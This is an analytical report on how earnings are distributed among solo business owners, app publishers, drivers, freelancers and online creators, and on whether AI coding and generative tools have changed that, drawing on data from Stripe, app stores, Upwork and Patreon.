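The number of solo owners with more than $1 million in annual revenue more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to Stripe data in The Peak, a business newsletter. Asia Business Daily's *Why Hire Employees?* reports that there are now thousands of these owners, and that the number with more than $10 million nearly tripled in the same period. Carey reports that the number with more than $100,000 has grown by a third since 2022.

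| Annual revenue of the solo business | Growth in the number of such businesses |
|---|---|
| Over $100,000 | About a third, since 2022 |
| Over $1 million | More than doubled, 2023 to 2025 |
| Over $10 million | Nearly tripled, 2023 to 2025 |

All three groups grew, so more solo owners are doing well. But growth was faster at each higher threshold, even though the period for the lowest one is longer. Among businesses above $1 million, the share above $10 million rose by somewhat less than half. If the three figures come from comparable sets of businesses, they show the distribution stretching at the top, as the Atlas ratio does.

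Tedeschi and colleagues write that Stripe can't distinguish solo owners from employers when businesses sign up. Its count of large solo businesses therefore depends on what it learns about them later, and could include firms with a few staff. Stripe has also grown. If owners moved to it from other payment companies, its count would rise even if no new million-dollar businesses had appeared.

Official figures can't easily show how much the number of high-revenue solo businesses has grown, because the Census Bureau changed its counting method in 2022. Until then, it assumed that any business above a certain revenue must have employees, and it reclassified solo businesses that crossed that threshold. When it raised the thresholds, the number of high-revenue nonemployer businesses jumped, so the increase in the official counts is partly due to the new method. Stripe's comparison starts in 2023,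 so it at least avoids this problem.

Tedeschi and colleagues also looked at new Stripe customers of every size. The share that reached $1 million in total revenue within a year was about 30% higher for those who joined in 2025 than for those who joined in 2023, and about three times as high as for those who joined in 2019. They argue from this that the new businesses are real. It is good evidence that many are, though an established business that switches to Stripe will also reach $1 million quickly. Like the other counts above a threshold, this share can rise while median revenue falls.

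### Solo founders against teams

*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, by Hyunso Kim, Hyo Kang and Jaeyong Song, covers 160,143 launches on Product Hunt between April 2020 and July 2025. The site records how many people made each product. From 2022 to 2025, solo launches grew nearly 90% more than team launches. The solo share rose most in categories where teams used to be common, such as business software and financial technology. This supports the idea that AI replaces a cofounder for some people.

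The share of solo launches that got an update on Product Hunt within twelve months fell from 4.9% before ChatGPT to 3% afterward. Solo launches roughly doubled over the period, so if these rates held for all of them, the number that got an update still rose by about a quarter. The measure is crude, since an owner who improves an app every week without announcing it on Product Hunt counts as having stopped. That may be why the share was so low even before ChatGPT.

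Product Hunt also ranks each day's launches by votes and comments. Teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50% to 53%, and the largest gains went to teams of more than five people. Over the same period, teams' share of all launches fell by about two percentage points. (An appendix table in the paper has it falling from 34% to 19%, but the paper's monthly counts put it at about 21% before ChatGPT, which agrees with the smaller fall.)

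The paper's counts allow an estimate of a launch's chance of reaching the top ten, assuming teams made 19% of launches after ChatGPT.

| | 32 months before ChatGPT | 32 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Solo launches | about 42,000 | about 87,000 |
| Solo launches in the daily top ten | 3,171 | 3,036 |
| Chance for a solo launch | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Team launches | about 11,000 | about 20,000 |
| Team launches in the daily top ten | 3,290 | 3,667 |
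| Chance for a team launch | 30% | 18% |

The number of solo launches doubled, but they took slightly fewer top-ten places. The top ten always has ten places, so the average product's chance of reaching it falls when launches double, and it fell for teams too. If every solo and team product had become twice as good, the ranking would look the same. The paper can therefore show that solo founders haven't caught up with teams, but not whether more solo founders are making good products than before.

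A Product Hunt ranking measures how much the site's visitors, many of them developers and investors, liked a product on one day, not how much it earned. Larger teams can also ask more friends and colleagues to vote, which would give them an advantage unrelated to what they built.

Stripe's revenue comparison supports the main finding, with some qualifications. Solo-founded startups on Stripe Atlas initially brought in more than those with several founders. By the twenty-fourth month, startups with several founders were ahead, and those in the top decile brought in 53% more than top-decile solo startups. The gap remained after accounting for investors' money. But among bootstrapped startups, which have no outside investors, the gap at the 99th percentile was only 5%.

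Investment may still be a factor. Solo founders made up 63% of new corporations on Stripe Atlas in the second quarter of 2026, but only a little over a third of new companies in Carta's data. According to the newsletter Solo Founders, Stripe counts companies when they incorporate, while Carta counts them once they start to raise money. The gap implies that many solo founders either can't raise money or don't try. Bena and colleagues found that new founders say less about raising capital, which suggests that a good number don't try.

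For the distribution of income, however, a company's revenue matters less than what each owner gets. Suppose a top-decile solo startup makes $100,000 and one with two founders makes 53% more, or $153,000. Each of the two founders gets $76,500 before costs, so the solo founder gets about 31% more than either of them. If three founders shared the $153,000, each would get $51,000. A solo founder can therefore earn more than each member of a team whose company has higher revenue, if costs are similar. Costs may well differ, because a solo founder is more likely to need to pay someone for skills they lack.

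## How are earnings distributed in app stores, and has AI changed that?

App stores are a good place to look for the superstar effect among solo owners because apps are scalable products, the stores rank them, and several firms have estimated publishers' sales for a decade or more. A publisher is the person or company that lists an app, so a solo owner with three apps counts once.

### The top 1% of publishers

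Catovic uses two widely cited figures, that the top 1% of publishers get 94% of revenue and 70% of downloads. Both come from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app sales. *94% of U.S. App Store Revenue Comes From the Top 1%* (Nelson, 2016) covers only Apple's U.S. store in the first three months of 2016.

The 94% and 70% figures cover different groups of publishers. The 94% covers the 62,300 that charged for an app or sold something inside one. The top 623 of these took about $1.34 billion of the $1.43 billion in revenue. The 70% covers 127,000 publishers, including those that charged nothing. Counting the non-earners in the revenue figure would raise the 94%, because the top 1% would then include about twice as many publishers. Neither group includes publishers whose apps never reached the store's charts.

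Sensor Tower later estimated worldwide figures for Apple's and Google's stores combined. *The Top 1% of App Publishers Generate 80% of All New Installs* (Williams, 2019) gives the share of downloads for the third quarter of 2019, and *Top 1% of Publishers Account for Over 80% of App Store Downloads* (iPhone in Canada, 2019) gives the revenue figures for the same quarter. *91% of App Revenue Comes from the Top 1% of Publishers* (Cruz, 2022) covers the first half of 2022.

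| Period | Stores | Top 1% share of revenue (earning publishers only) | Top 1% share of downloads (all publishers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2016 | Apple, United States | 94% | 70% |
| Third quarter of 2019 | Apple and Google, worldwide | 93% | 80% |
| First half of 2022 | Apple and Google, worldwide | 91% | 79% |

The last download figure may be too low, since Cruz's totals (72 billion for the top 1% and 15 billion for everyone else) put the top 1%'s share at 83%. The revenue figures are consistent. Between 2019 and 2022, the top 1%'s share of revenue fell from about 93% to 91%. AI agents couldn't build apps then, so they didn't cause the drop, but the top share can evidently fall while the number of publishers grows.

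A solo owner has little hope of displacing leaders such as Tencent, which took in $3.3 billion in the first half of 2022, so the money outside the top 1% matters more. The 183,000 earning publishers outside the top 1% shared about $4 billion in that half-year, an average of roughly $22,000 each, though few got close to that. Among about 29,000 publishers of App Store games in the first ten months of 2020, half took in less than $1,000 and 940 took 98% of the money, according to Sensor Tower figures published by PocketGamer.biz.

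### Why the leaders stay ahead

Reinforcement puts new apps at a disadvantage because they start with no rank or reviews. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that about 79% of new iPhone apps released at the start of 2025 received fewer than ten ratings in their first three months.

Advertising is a way round this, but only for owners whose new users bring in more than the advertisements cost. RevenueCat, which makes software for managing subscriptions, reports in *State of Subscription Apps 2026* (2026) that apps that make people pay before they can use them earn about $2.32 per install within two weeks, while free apps with paid extras earn about $0.27. If an install costs $1 in advertising, an owner of a paid app who spends $1,000 gets back $2,320 in that time and can spend the profit on more advertising. An owner of a free app gets back $270 and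 may run out of money before the users who pay later make up the difference.

Kharlan (2026), in *94.5% of subscription revenue goes to 10% of apps*, explains how such a lead compounds. Apps with more revenue can run more tests of prices and payment screens. The tests raise what each customer pays, and the extra money buys more users. In data from Adapty, another seller of subscription software, apps that ran at least 50 tests had a median revenue of $914,734, against $48,848 for apps that ran one. Much of this gap probably reflects bigger apps running more tests rather than tests increasing revenue, since an app needs a lot of users to detect a difference between two prices.

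AI also helps the top earners advertise. In 2025, 56 of the 100 highest-grossing mobile games used AI-generated advertisements, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *1.4 million apps launched in 2025, but only 10% broke through* (2026).

Subscriptions bring in almost half of developers' revenue, according to Appfigures data reported in 9to5Mac's *Almost half of developer revenue now comes from subscriptions*. They favour apps that have had time to build up paying users. In January 2026, apps launched before 2020 earned 69% of all subscription revenue, and apps launched in 2025 or later earned 3%.

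Loyal old customers explain only part of this. In RevenueCat's data, the median app keeps between 27% and 28% of its subscribers for a year, so even an old app has to keep winning new ones. Most of the weakest older apps have also gone, while the 2025 group still includes its failures, and many of its apps had been on sale for only a few months.

### Twice as many new apps

The number of new apps fell for years before AI coding tools arrived. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* puts releases on Apple's store at more than 1 million in 2016 and 424,000 in 2023. They recovered slightly to 448,000 in 2024, then rose 24% to 557,000 in 2025. Sensor Tower's estimate for 2025 is nearly 600,000, up 30%.

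Growth in new apps has since accelerated. The Information reports that Apple's store gained 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. By the end of June the year's total was about 560,000, double the number in the first half of 2025, according to The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. That implies about 324,000 in the second quarter. If this pace continues, 2026 will beat the record set in 2016.

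Across all stores, the data firm AppMagic counted more than 1.4 million new apps in 2025, up 25%, and judged that only about one in ten got meaningful attention. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) advises being very skeptical of such firms' reports. The firms' estimates for the 2016 peak differ by more than 100,000 apps, but they agree that the recent rise is large and sped up in 2025 and 2026.

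Downloads on Apple's store grew only 3% in 2025, to 35.4 billion, and 2% in the first half of 2026, so twice as many new apps are competing for almost the same number of downloads.

### From code to finished software

AI has increased the amount of code programmers write far more than the amount of software they release. Demirer and colleagues measured this by following more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied data on who used its AI tools. The researchers compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier, before most people had such tools.

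The study covers three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone until they finish a task. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of the work | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
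| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers may take up a new tool just as they start a busy spell, which would make the tool's effect look larger than it is. To check, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, raised them by 23%. Interactive agents raised them by 109%, so a busy spell can't explain most of the gain.

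Demirer and colleagues blame the shrinkage on the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At 0 they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and at high values one can stand in for the other. The estimate is 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human work. If output at one stage is G times what it was, output at the next becomes

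$$G_{\text{next}} = \left(0.75\,G^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

where 0.75 is the estimated weight of the earlier stage and the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Doubling the output of one stage raises the next by 43%. Even unlimited output raises it by only 59%. Five such steps separate writing code from releasing software, and after all five, unlimited code would raise releases by about 9%. Autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, raised releases by 10%.

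Interactive agents raised releases by a further 20% because they also help with some of the later steps. The bottleneck eases whenever agents take over another human step, so the 0.25 isn't a permanent limit on AI. The model also assumes developers spend the same effort on each step as before. But a solo owner who no longer writes code can spend that time on testing and release, so the true limit is probably higher.

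### From software to users

The same study counted new products in four marketplaces. Monthly releases on Apple's app store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 before AI agents to about 100,000 by April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Monthly releases on Google's Android store recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 after a long decline. Releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not increase.

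The researchers then totaled the ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months. This total would have grown if the extra products had attracted extra users, but it stayed about the same on Apple's and Google's app stores between 2024 and 2025 and continued to fall on Chrome. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

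Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the additional products aren't reaching anyone, which is well supported. They also conclude that this rules out people switching to niche apps that suit them better, which goes too far. Applying their percentages to Sensor Tower's counts gives about 9,000 new iPhone apps a month with at least ten ratings in early 2025 and about 11,000 in early 2026. Ten ratings is a low threshold, and with total use flat, the average app that reached it had a smaller audience than before. Still, this resembles what happened to books on Amazon, where a surge in releases brought more titles with modest use.

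The data don't show whether the new apps are worse or just harder to find. Either crowding of the kind Catovic models or a lot of unfinished apps would produce the same flat total. Three months is also a short time for an app without an advertising budget to attract users.

### What subscription apps earn

The best data on app income, as opposed to ratings or downloads, come from RevenueCat, whose 2026 report covers more than 115,000 apps with over $16 billion in revenue. PPC Land (2026) puts RevenueCat's share of all subscription app revenue at about 20%. *Mobile App Revenue in 2025* (2025) quotes the previous edition of RevenueCat's report, which covered over 75,000 apps.

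| New subscription apps | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter, monthly revenue after one year | $19 or less | $16 or less |
| Typical app | – | $72 |
| Top quarter | – | over $429 |
| Top tenth | – | over $2,574 |
| Top 5% | $8,880 | about $7,000 (estimated) |
| Reached $1,000 a month within two years | 19% | 17% |
| Reached $10,000 a month within two years | 5.3% | 4.6% |

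The $8,880 appears to be monthly, like the 2026 figures. I estimated the top 5% for 2026 from the median and the top tenth, assuming log-normal revenue. On that estimate, the top 5% still earn over 400 times as much as the bottom quarter, as in 2025, but both groups earn slightly less. The gap had already grown significantly between the 2024 and 2025 editions.

These figures overstate what the typical new app earns, because RevenueCat includes only apps with subscription revenue and a minimum number of installs or amount of revenue. Even so, an app that just makes the top tenth takes in about $31,000 a year before the store's commission. The owner in the earlier example needed $50,000 in revenue to make a living, so more than nine in ten of these apps fall short of that, though some owners have several apps.

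The number of successful apps can hold steady even if the success rate falls. Launches of subscription apps rose from about 2,000 a month in January 2022 to more than 14,700 in January 2026. With seven times as many launches, the share that reach $10,000 a month could fall from 5.3% to 0.8% and the number would still be about the same. It is too early to know how most of these apps will do.

### Is the top share rising?

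RevenueCat found that monthly subscription revenue at the median app grew 5.3% between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. The top quarter of apps grew by at least 80% and the top tenth by over 306%, while the bottom quarter shrank by at least 33%. The company calls this a "winner-take-more market".

Growth rates can't show that, because the fastest-growing apps aren't necessarily the largest. An app that goes from $100 to $406 a month has grown 306% but added only $306, while one that goes from $1 million to $1.05 million has grown 5% and added $50,000.

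Suppose a market has one app that makes $90,000 a month and ten that each make $1,000 a month. Over a year, the big app's revenue grows 5%. Three of the small apps grow 306%, four grow 5% and three shrink by 33%. The big app's share of revenue falls from 90% to 84%, even though growth rates are about as unequal as those in RevenueCat's data.

Kharlan reports that in Adapty's data, the top 10% of apps took 92.7% of subscription revenue in 2023 and take 94.5% now. The share going to the other 90% fell by about a quarter, from 7.3% to 5.5%. In the latest year, median monthly revenue fell from $627 to $492, while 31% more apps launched than in the year before.

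If revenue is log-normal, the spread rose from about 2.74 to 2.88, or 5%. That is much smaller than the 15% change among solo founders on Stripe Atlas, although the Stripe comparison covers four years.

As on Stripe Atlas, newcomers who earn almost nothing probably account for a good part of the rise in the top 10%'s share, because adding them means more apps count as the top 10%. If earnings were spread as they were in 2023, adding 7% more such apps would be enough to explain the fall in the median. Two years of such additions would lift the top 10%'s share to about 93.8%, which would account for more than half of the observed rise. Tracking a fixed number of apps, such as the top 1,000, would avoid this problem. Sensor Tower has the data, and an update of its 2022 estimate would be the best single test of whether AI has made app stores more concentrated.

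### New leaders and new niches

AI has already changed which apps lead. AppMagic estimates that revenue from generative AI apps rose 273% in 2025. Non-gaming apps overtook games in monthly revenue in September of that year, with gains across many categories. Spending on games was 4.5% lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before (Mendes, 2026, *Non-gaming apps drove mobile spending growth in Q2*). RevenueCat reports that apps launched in 2022 and 2023 together earn more than those launched in 2020 and 2021, because of a few breakout successes. New apps can therefore still become top earners, but there are still few top earners.

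The newest leaders may not last. RevenueCat finds that AI-powered apps earn 41% more from each paying user but lose subscribers 30% faster.

RevenueCat's chief executive, Jacob Eiting, expects the glut to be a temporary shock. He argues that lower development costs make apps worthwhile in niches where they could not make money before, and that people will spend more as they find more solutions to their problems. Recent spending figures give this mixed support. Non-gaming revenue grew 19% in 2025, but Apple described its App Store's performance in the three months to September 2026 as "similar to the prior year", according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple says mobile gaming headwinds held App Store performance flat* (2026). Court rulings that forced Apple to open up its stores also held back Apple's figures, so developers may have done better than Apple did.

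Apps for business customers are the most promising niche in the data. A quarter of new business apps make more than $4,554 a month one year after launch, according to PPC Land. The same cutoff is $552 for games and $429 for all apps. Solo founders on Stripe also earned more when they sold to businesses.

Shopify's app store, which sells tools to online shops, is less concentrated than the phone stores. *Scale, Concentration, and Entry Timing in the Shopify App Ecosystem* (2026) measures each category with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 1 when one product has every customer and 0.1 when ten products share them equally. In September 2025 it was below 0.15, which counts as low, in 28 of the 55 categories studied, and high in only 11. The top five apps still had 71% of a category's installs on average. So about half of the categories have room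 for several leading apps, but not for dozens. These figures cover installs, and revenue may well be more unequal.

Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago, had modest success with his first mobile apps. The Star reports that he spent seven weeks on InfoDrizzle, a news reader, which has had 1,300 downloads and made about $500 in profit. He then spent about a week building Stampa, which turns photos into digital postage stamps. It has had 20,000 downloads and made about $3,000. If he worked 40 hours that week and his time was worth $40 an hour, he put $1,600 of work into Stampa. Stampa therefore covered the value of his time, but InfoDrizzle almost certainly didn't.

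Trying again quickly improves an owner's odds. If 17% of apps reach $1,000 a month within two years, and if only luck decided which ones, an owner who launched five would have a 61% chance that at least one got there. But skill and advertising budgets matter too, so someone whose first four apps failed probably has less than a 17% chance with the fifth. As more owners launch several apps, the 17% is also likely to fall.

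## How are earnings distributed among freelancers, gig workers and online creators?

If Rosen's theory is right, earnings should be fairly equal in services such as driving, where each worker can serve only a limited number of customers, and very unequal for products such as songs and videos, which can be copied for any number of customers. Freelancers' work falls in between, since a designer sells hours of work but delivers a file, and can reuse parts of it for the next client. Drivers, freelancers and online creators make a good test of the theory because they all sell through platforms that almost anyone can join.

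### Drivers

Uber drivers in Chicago grossed $29.35 an hour in 2024 and kept $23.01 after costs such as fuel, according to HR&A Advisors (2025), a consultancy that used earnings figures reported by Uber. Its estimates for Philadelphia and Portland are $21.29 and $21.82.

Researchers at UC Berkeley (2024) found much worse results in data on 52,370 trips by 1,088 drivers on six passenger and delivery platforms. In each of the five metropolitan areas they studied, most drivers earned less than the minimum wage over a whole shift after expenses. The median for passenger drivers in California was $7.63 an hour with tips, after subtracting expenses, the payroll taxes an employer would have paid, and the value of the benefits an employee would have received.

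Waiting time can affect drivers' hourly earnings almost as much as costs do. *New data on ridesharing driver earnings* (Mandel, 2024) reports Lyft's estimate that its drivers earned a median of $23.46 after expenses per "engaged hour" in the second half of 2023, a measure that excludes time spent waiting for a request. At that rate, a driver who waits 25 minutes of every hour would keep about $13.70 per hour online. A Lyft driver in Denver put the real rate at about $14, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. Estimates also depend heavily on method. In 2018 Stephen Zoepf, who had co-written an MIT working paper on driver profits, recalculated its median in response to criticism from Uber. The median rose to $10 an hour, with 4% of drivers losing money (Fortune, 2018).

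New drivers lower everyone's pay mainly by making drivers wait longer between passengers. If passengers in a city need 10,000 hours of driving a day and drivers are online for 15,000 hours, each driver has a passenger for 40 minutes of every hour and keeps $15.64 an hour at Lyft's engaged rate. If new drivers raise the total to 20,000 hours, each has a passenger for 30 minutes of every hour and keeps $11.73, even though fares haven't changed.

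Drivers face the same crowding as apps in an app store, but it stops sooner. Drivers compete only during the hours they work, so people stop joining once the pay falls below what they could earn elsewhere. An app keeps competing for customers long after its owner stops working on it.

AI agents can't drive, and there's no sign yet that they have changed drivers' pay. Gross pay per trip rose 3.6% in 2025, according to Gridwise's *The 2026 Annual Gig Mobility Report* (2026).

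### Freelance marketplaces

Most people who sign up to freelance online never get a job that way. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021) estimated in *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?* that freelance platforms had 163 million registered profiles. About 19 million (12%) had ever obtained work, and 5 million (3%) had completed ten projects or earned $1,000. Many of the rest are probably duplicates or abandoned accounts, so someone who makes a real effort has better odds than these figures suggest.

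Even people who apply for jobs have poor odds of getting one. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, studied hourly jobs on a large platform between 2008 and 2010. In an average month, about 16,600 people applied for 5,600 jobs, and 1,100 of them were hired.

Stanton and Thomas estimate that hired workers earned 28% more than their costs, including the value of their time, despite competing with many other applicants. Buyers care about more than price. They chose an applicant from the cheapest tenth only slightly more than 10% of the time, and a profile one standard deviation stronger affected an applicant's chance of being hired as much as a 38% change in price.

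Buyers also look at only 18 applicants on average, mostly the earliest, so similar workers often don't compete directly. As a result, the workers who are hired make a profit, which totaled $4.52 million over the 30 months. Stanton and Thomas estimate that the gain to all workers was $2.05 million after subtracting the value of about five minutes of work for every application, including the failed ones.

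These data are old, but in a 2023 survey of 113 workers, the reported markups were similar.

Reviews give established freelancers an advantage over newcomers. Research cited in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) finds that an early reputation leads to more hiring later, and that clients who try cheap freelancers with weak reputations tend to switch to better-reviewed ones after a bad result. Newcomers therefore have their best chance with inexperienced clients, who are also the most likely to leave after one job.

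Siddiq and Zhang's data cover 49,610 Upwork freelancers between January 2021 and March 2026. All of them had won at least one contract in 2022, so they were past the hardest step, winning a first contract. They averaged 2.17 contracts a quarter but won none in 52% of quarters. If contract counts among active freelancers are log-normal, the busiest 1% won about 14% of all contracts in a typical quarter. Their share of earnings was probably larger, because contracts differ in size.

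### Creators

Online creators, who sell or give away copies of their work, have far more unequal earnings than freelancers and gig workers. After Twitch's payment records leaked in October 2021, press reports said that the top 1% of streamers had received over half of the revenue and that most streamers had made less than $120. *Stripe sees big value in creators*, an Indie Hackers post that repeats these figures, adds that the ten largest publications on Substack, a newsletter service, together made over $20 million a year.

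*PopFactor* (2018) followed Twitch streamers for a year after they opened an account. Nearly 45% never received a "cheer", a small payment from a viewer, and the top tenth received more than 90% of all cheers. Followers were less concentrated, with the top tenth having 72% of them.

Some of the best data come from Patreon, where fans pay creators a monthly subscription. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2025) uses purchased records of monthly earnings for March 2018, 2021 and 2024, and groups creators by the social network where they find their audience. Among creators making more than $10 a month, the median ranged from $46 for those on Twitch to $72 for those on Twitter, while the means were between $149 and $373. If earnings followed a log-normal distribution, these figures would imply that the top 1% received around 30% of the total. That is probably too low, because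 Patreon's highest earners make more than a log-normal distribution would predict.

Strauss and colleagues describe top creators' earnings with a power law, in which the number of creators falls by a fixed proportion each time earnings rise tenfold. On Instagram in 2021, about one in thirteen creators who had reached a given level in this upper range earned ten times that level. By 2024, one in seven did. Earnings also became more concentrated among creators on YouTube, Twitch and Facebook.

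The researchers suspect that recommendation algorithms are responsible, because they show people what is already popular. They also admit that a different mix of creators could have joined Patreon. Their claim that more concentrated platforms leave creators with lower average earnings is weaker, because YouTube has both the most concentrated earnings and the highest mean of the four networks just mentioned.

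Virtual YouTubers, who stream as animated characters, show a similar trend. The Gini coefficient of their income from viewers' paid messages rose from about 0.60 in 2018 to 0.75 in 2023, according to *Who Reaps All the Superchats?* (2025). A quarter of them never received a paid message. Most of the rise came before generative AI was widely available, so any later increase in concentration among creators would not necessarily be due to AI.

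Spotify's official figures cover only its more successful artists. It paid out more than $11 billion in 2025 (Spotify, 2026). Eighty artists generated over $10 million each, 1,500 over $1 million and 13,800 over $100,000. The artist in 100,000th place generated about $7,300. If earnings within each band follow a power law, the top 13,800 artists generated between two-thirds and four-fifths of the total payout. The money goes to whoever owns the rights, including record labels, so an artist's take-home income can be much smaller.

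### The three compared

The top share for drivers in this table is an illustration. If the top 1% worked 60 hours a week at one and a half times the average hourly rate, and the average driver worked 15 hours, the top 1% would earn 6% of total driver earnings.

| | Driving | Freelance marketplaces | Creator platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits one person's sales | Hours | Hours, though files and templates can be reused | Only the size of the audience |
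| People who joined but earned nothing | Few, if they accept trips | 88% of registered profiles (2021) | Nearly 45% of new Twitch streamers received no cheers (2018) |
| Typical result | $21 to $23 an hour after costs on Uber (averages, 2024), but below the minimum wage for most drivers in UC Berkeley's sample (2024) | No contracts in a typical quarter, even for established Upwork freelancers (2021–26) | $46 to $72 a month on Patreon, among those making over $10 (2018–24) |
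| Top 1%'s share | About 6% (illustration) | About 14% of Upwork contracts (estimate) | About 30% on Patreon (estimate), over 50% on Twitch (2021) |

The top earners' share of income rises as work becomes easier to copy, as Rosen's theory predicts. The share of people who earn nothing doesn't follow the same order and is highest on the freelance marketplaces. Many of those people may never have tried to sell, since opening an account is free on most of these platforms.

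### What happened to freelancers after ChatGPT

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou published one of the first studies of AI's effect on freelancers. According to their summary in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer*, freelancers in occupations exposed to AI had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after new AI tools came out in 2022. Experienced freelancers lost the most.

A widely repeated figure for the extra income that higher-earning freelancers lost can't be right as stated. *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, quotes Hui as saying that each extra 1% of past earnings meant a further 1.7% fall in monthly income. A freelancer who used to earn twice as much as another would then lose about 70% more of their income, which is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 5%. The finding that higher earners lost more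 is more believable than the size of the figure.

In *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (2025), Ole Teutloff and colleagues sorted job postings on a large platform into 116 kinds of skill. Demand for work that ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below its expected trend, with the sharpest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine-learning programming rose 24%, and demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled, but novices lost work even in the fields that AI helped.

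The best recent evidence is Siddiq and Zhang's study of Upwork, with data through March 2026. They compared job categories by the share of tasks that a language model could make at least twice as fast, from 2% in photography to 80% in legal translation. After ChatGPT's release, contracts per freelancer fell 7% in the most exposed category relative to an unexposed one, and the gap was 9.6% in the last year of the data.

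Siddiq and Zhang then asked what clients were paying attention to. For each quarter, they trained a model to predict how many contracts a freelancer would win, using the freelancer's self-description, education and work history, reviews and ratings, and hourly price. They ran the model with every combination of these four kinds of information and averaged how much each kind changed the prediction.

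In the most exposed work, reviews lost about as much influence (2.9%) as self-description (2.8%) and education and work history (2.4%), while price gained 1.1%. Clients might have been expected to rely more on reviews now that anyone can produce a polished pitch. Part of the decline is automatic, because the four parts have to add up to a prediction that was itself falling, but this doesn't explain the rise in the influence of price.

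Siddiq and Zhang compared freelancers whose profiles ranked in the top half before ChatGPT with those in the bottom half. The top half's lead shrank by 6.2% more in the work most exposed to AI than in unexposed work, and by 10.3% more in the year to March 2026. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers in that last year. Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditization, meaning that clients think AI has made freelancers' work more alike and so care less about who does it.

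NUS's *Levelling the playing field* reports a similar narrowing of the gap between native and non-native English speakers. Freelance work declined overall, but non-native speakers' total earnings improved by 5.5% relative to those of native speakers, and they moved to contracts with higher budgets.

Together, these studies suggest that AI has made freelance earnings more equal in work exposed to it, mostly by taking work away from stronger freelancers. This is the reverse of the superstar effect, but it doesn't help participation, because there is less work to share.

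Siddiq and Zhang count contracts, not money, so a strong freelancer who gave up ten small jobs for one large project would look like someone losing demand. Upwork's results for the third quarter of 2026 suggest that this is happening to some extent. Spending per contract rose 9% in a year, to a record, and contracts worth at least $100,000 grew 7% (Upwork, 2026). Siddiq and Zhang's sample also leaves out newcomers who started after 2022 and people who had closed their accounts by March 2026.

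Upwork's *Future Workforce Index 2026* points to a divide between kinds of AI work. The company reports that the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year while pay per contract fell 13%, so total pay rose by about 65% but was spread over many more contracts. Freelancers doing complex work with AI earned 45% more than the year before. Upwork profits when clients believe they still need experts, which may have influenced its choice of categories, but the split resembles the one that Teutloff and colleagues found.

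These findings are consistent if AI's effect on freelancers depends on whether it does the job or creates a need for someone who understands it. Translators with excellent reviews lost part of their advantage because clients decided a cheaper translator with AI was good enough. Chatbot builders gained because clients couldn't do the work themselves, but that advantage could disappear as agents improve. AI-related work is still a small part of the market, at $112 million of the $914 million clients spent through Upwork that quarter.

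### Books, images and songs made with AI

Creators' products are easy to copy, and AI has made many of them easy to produce too. The share of new Amazon books with detectable AI text rose from roughly zero in 2022 to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and over 60% during 2025, according to the May 2026 version of Reimers and Waldfogel's study, quoted in Conversable Economist's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026). Amazon disputes that total releases have tripled, citing internal figures it hasn't shared (FlowingData, 2026).

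Some authors have tried to succeed by publishing many books. The tenth most prolific author in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample released about 20 books a year until 2022 and more than 100 in 2025. One author who started in 2024 or 2025 has 456 titles, which had received 37 ratings in total by early 2026. The other prolific newcomers had received no ratings.

AI books have fewer readers than other books, but Reimers and Waldfogel find that most of the gap is explained by who uses AI, since authors whose earlier books sold poorly are much more likely to use it. The gap narrowed substantially between 2023 and 2025, while the number and quality of books written without AI stayed stable. More authors have a few readers, but people still write most of the bestsellers.

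Human image makers have lost more than authors. Goldberg and Lam (2025), as summarized by Reimers and Waldfogel, found that AI tools brought more sellers and more variety to a large online image marketplace but sharply displaced images made without AI. Freelance illustrators have also lost work. Job postings for image creation fell by about 17%, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). Buyers of generic images, such as a picture of a handshake, rarely care who made them, whereas readers often follow an author.

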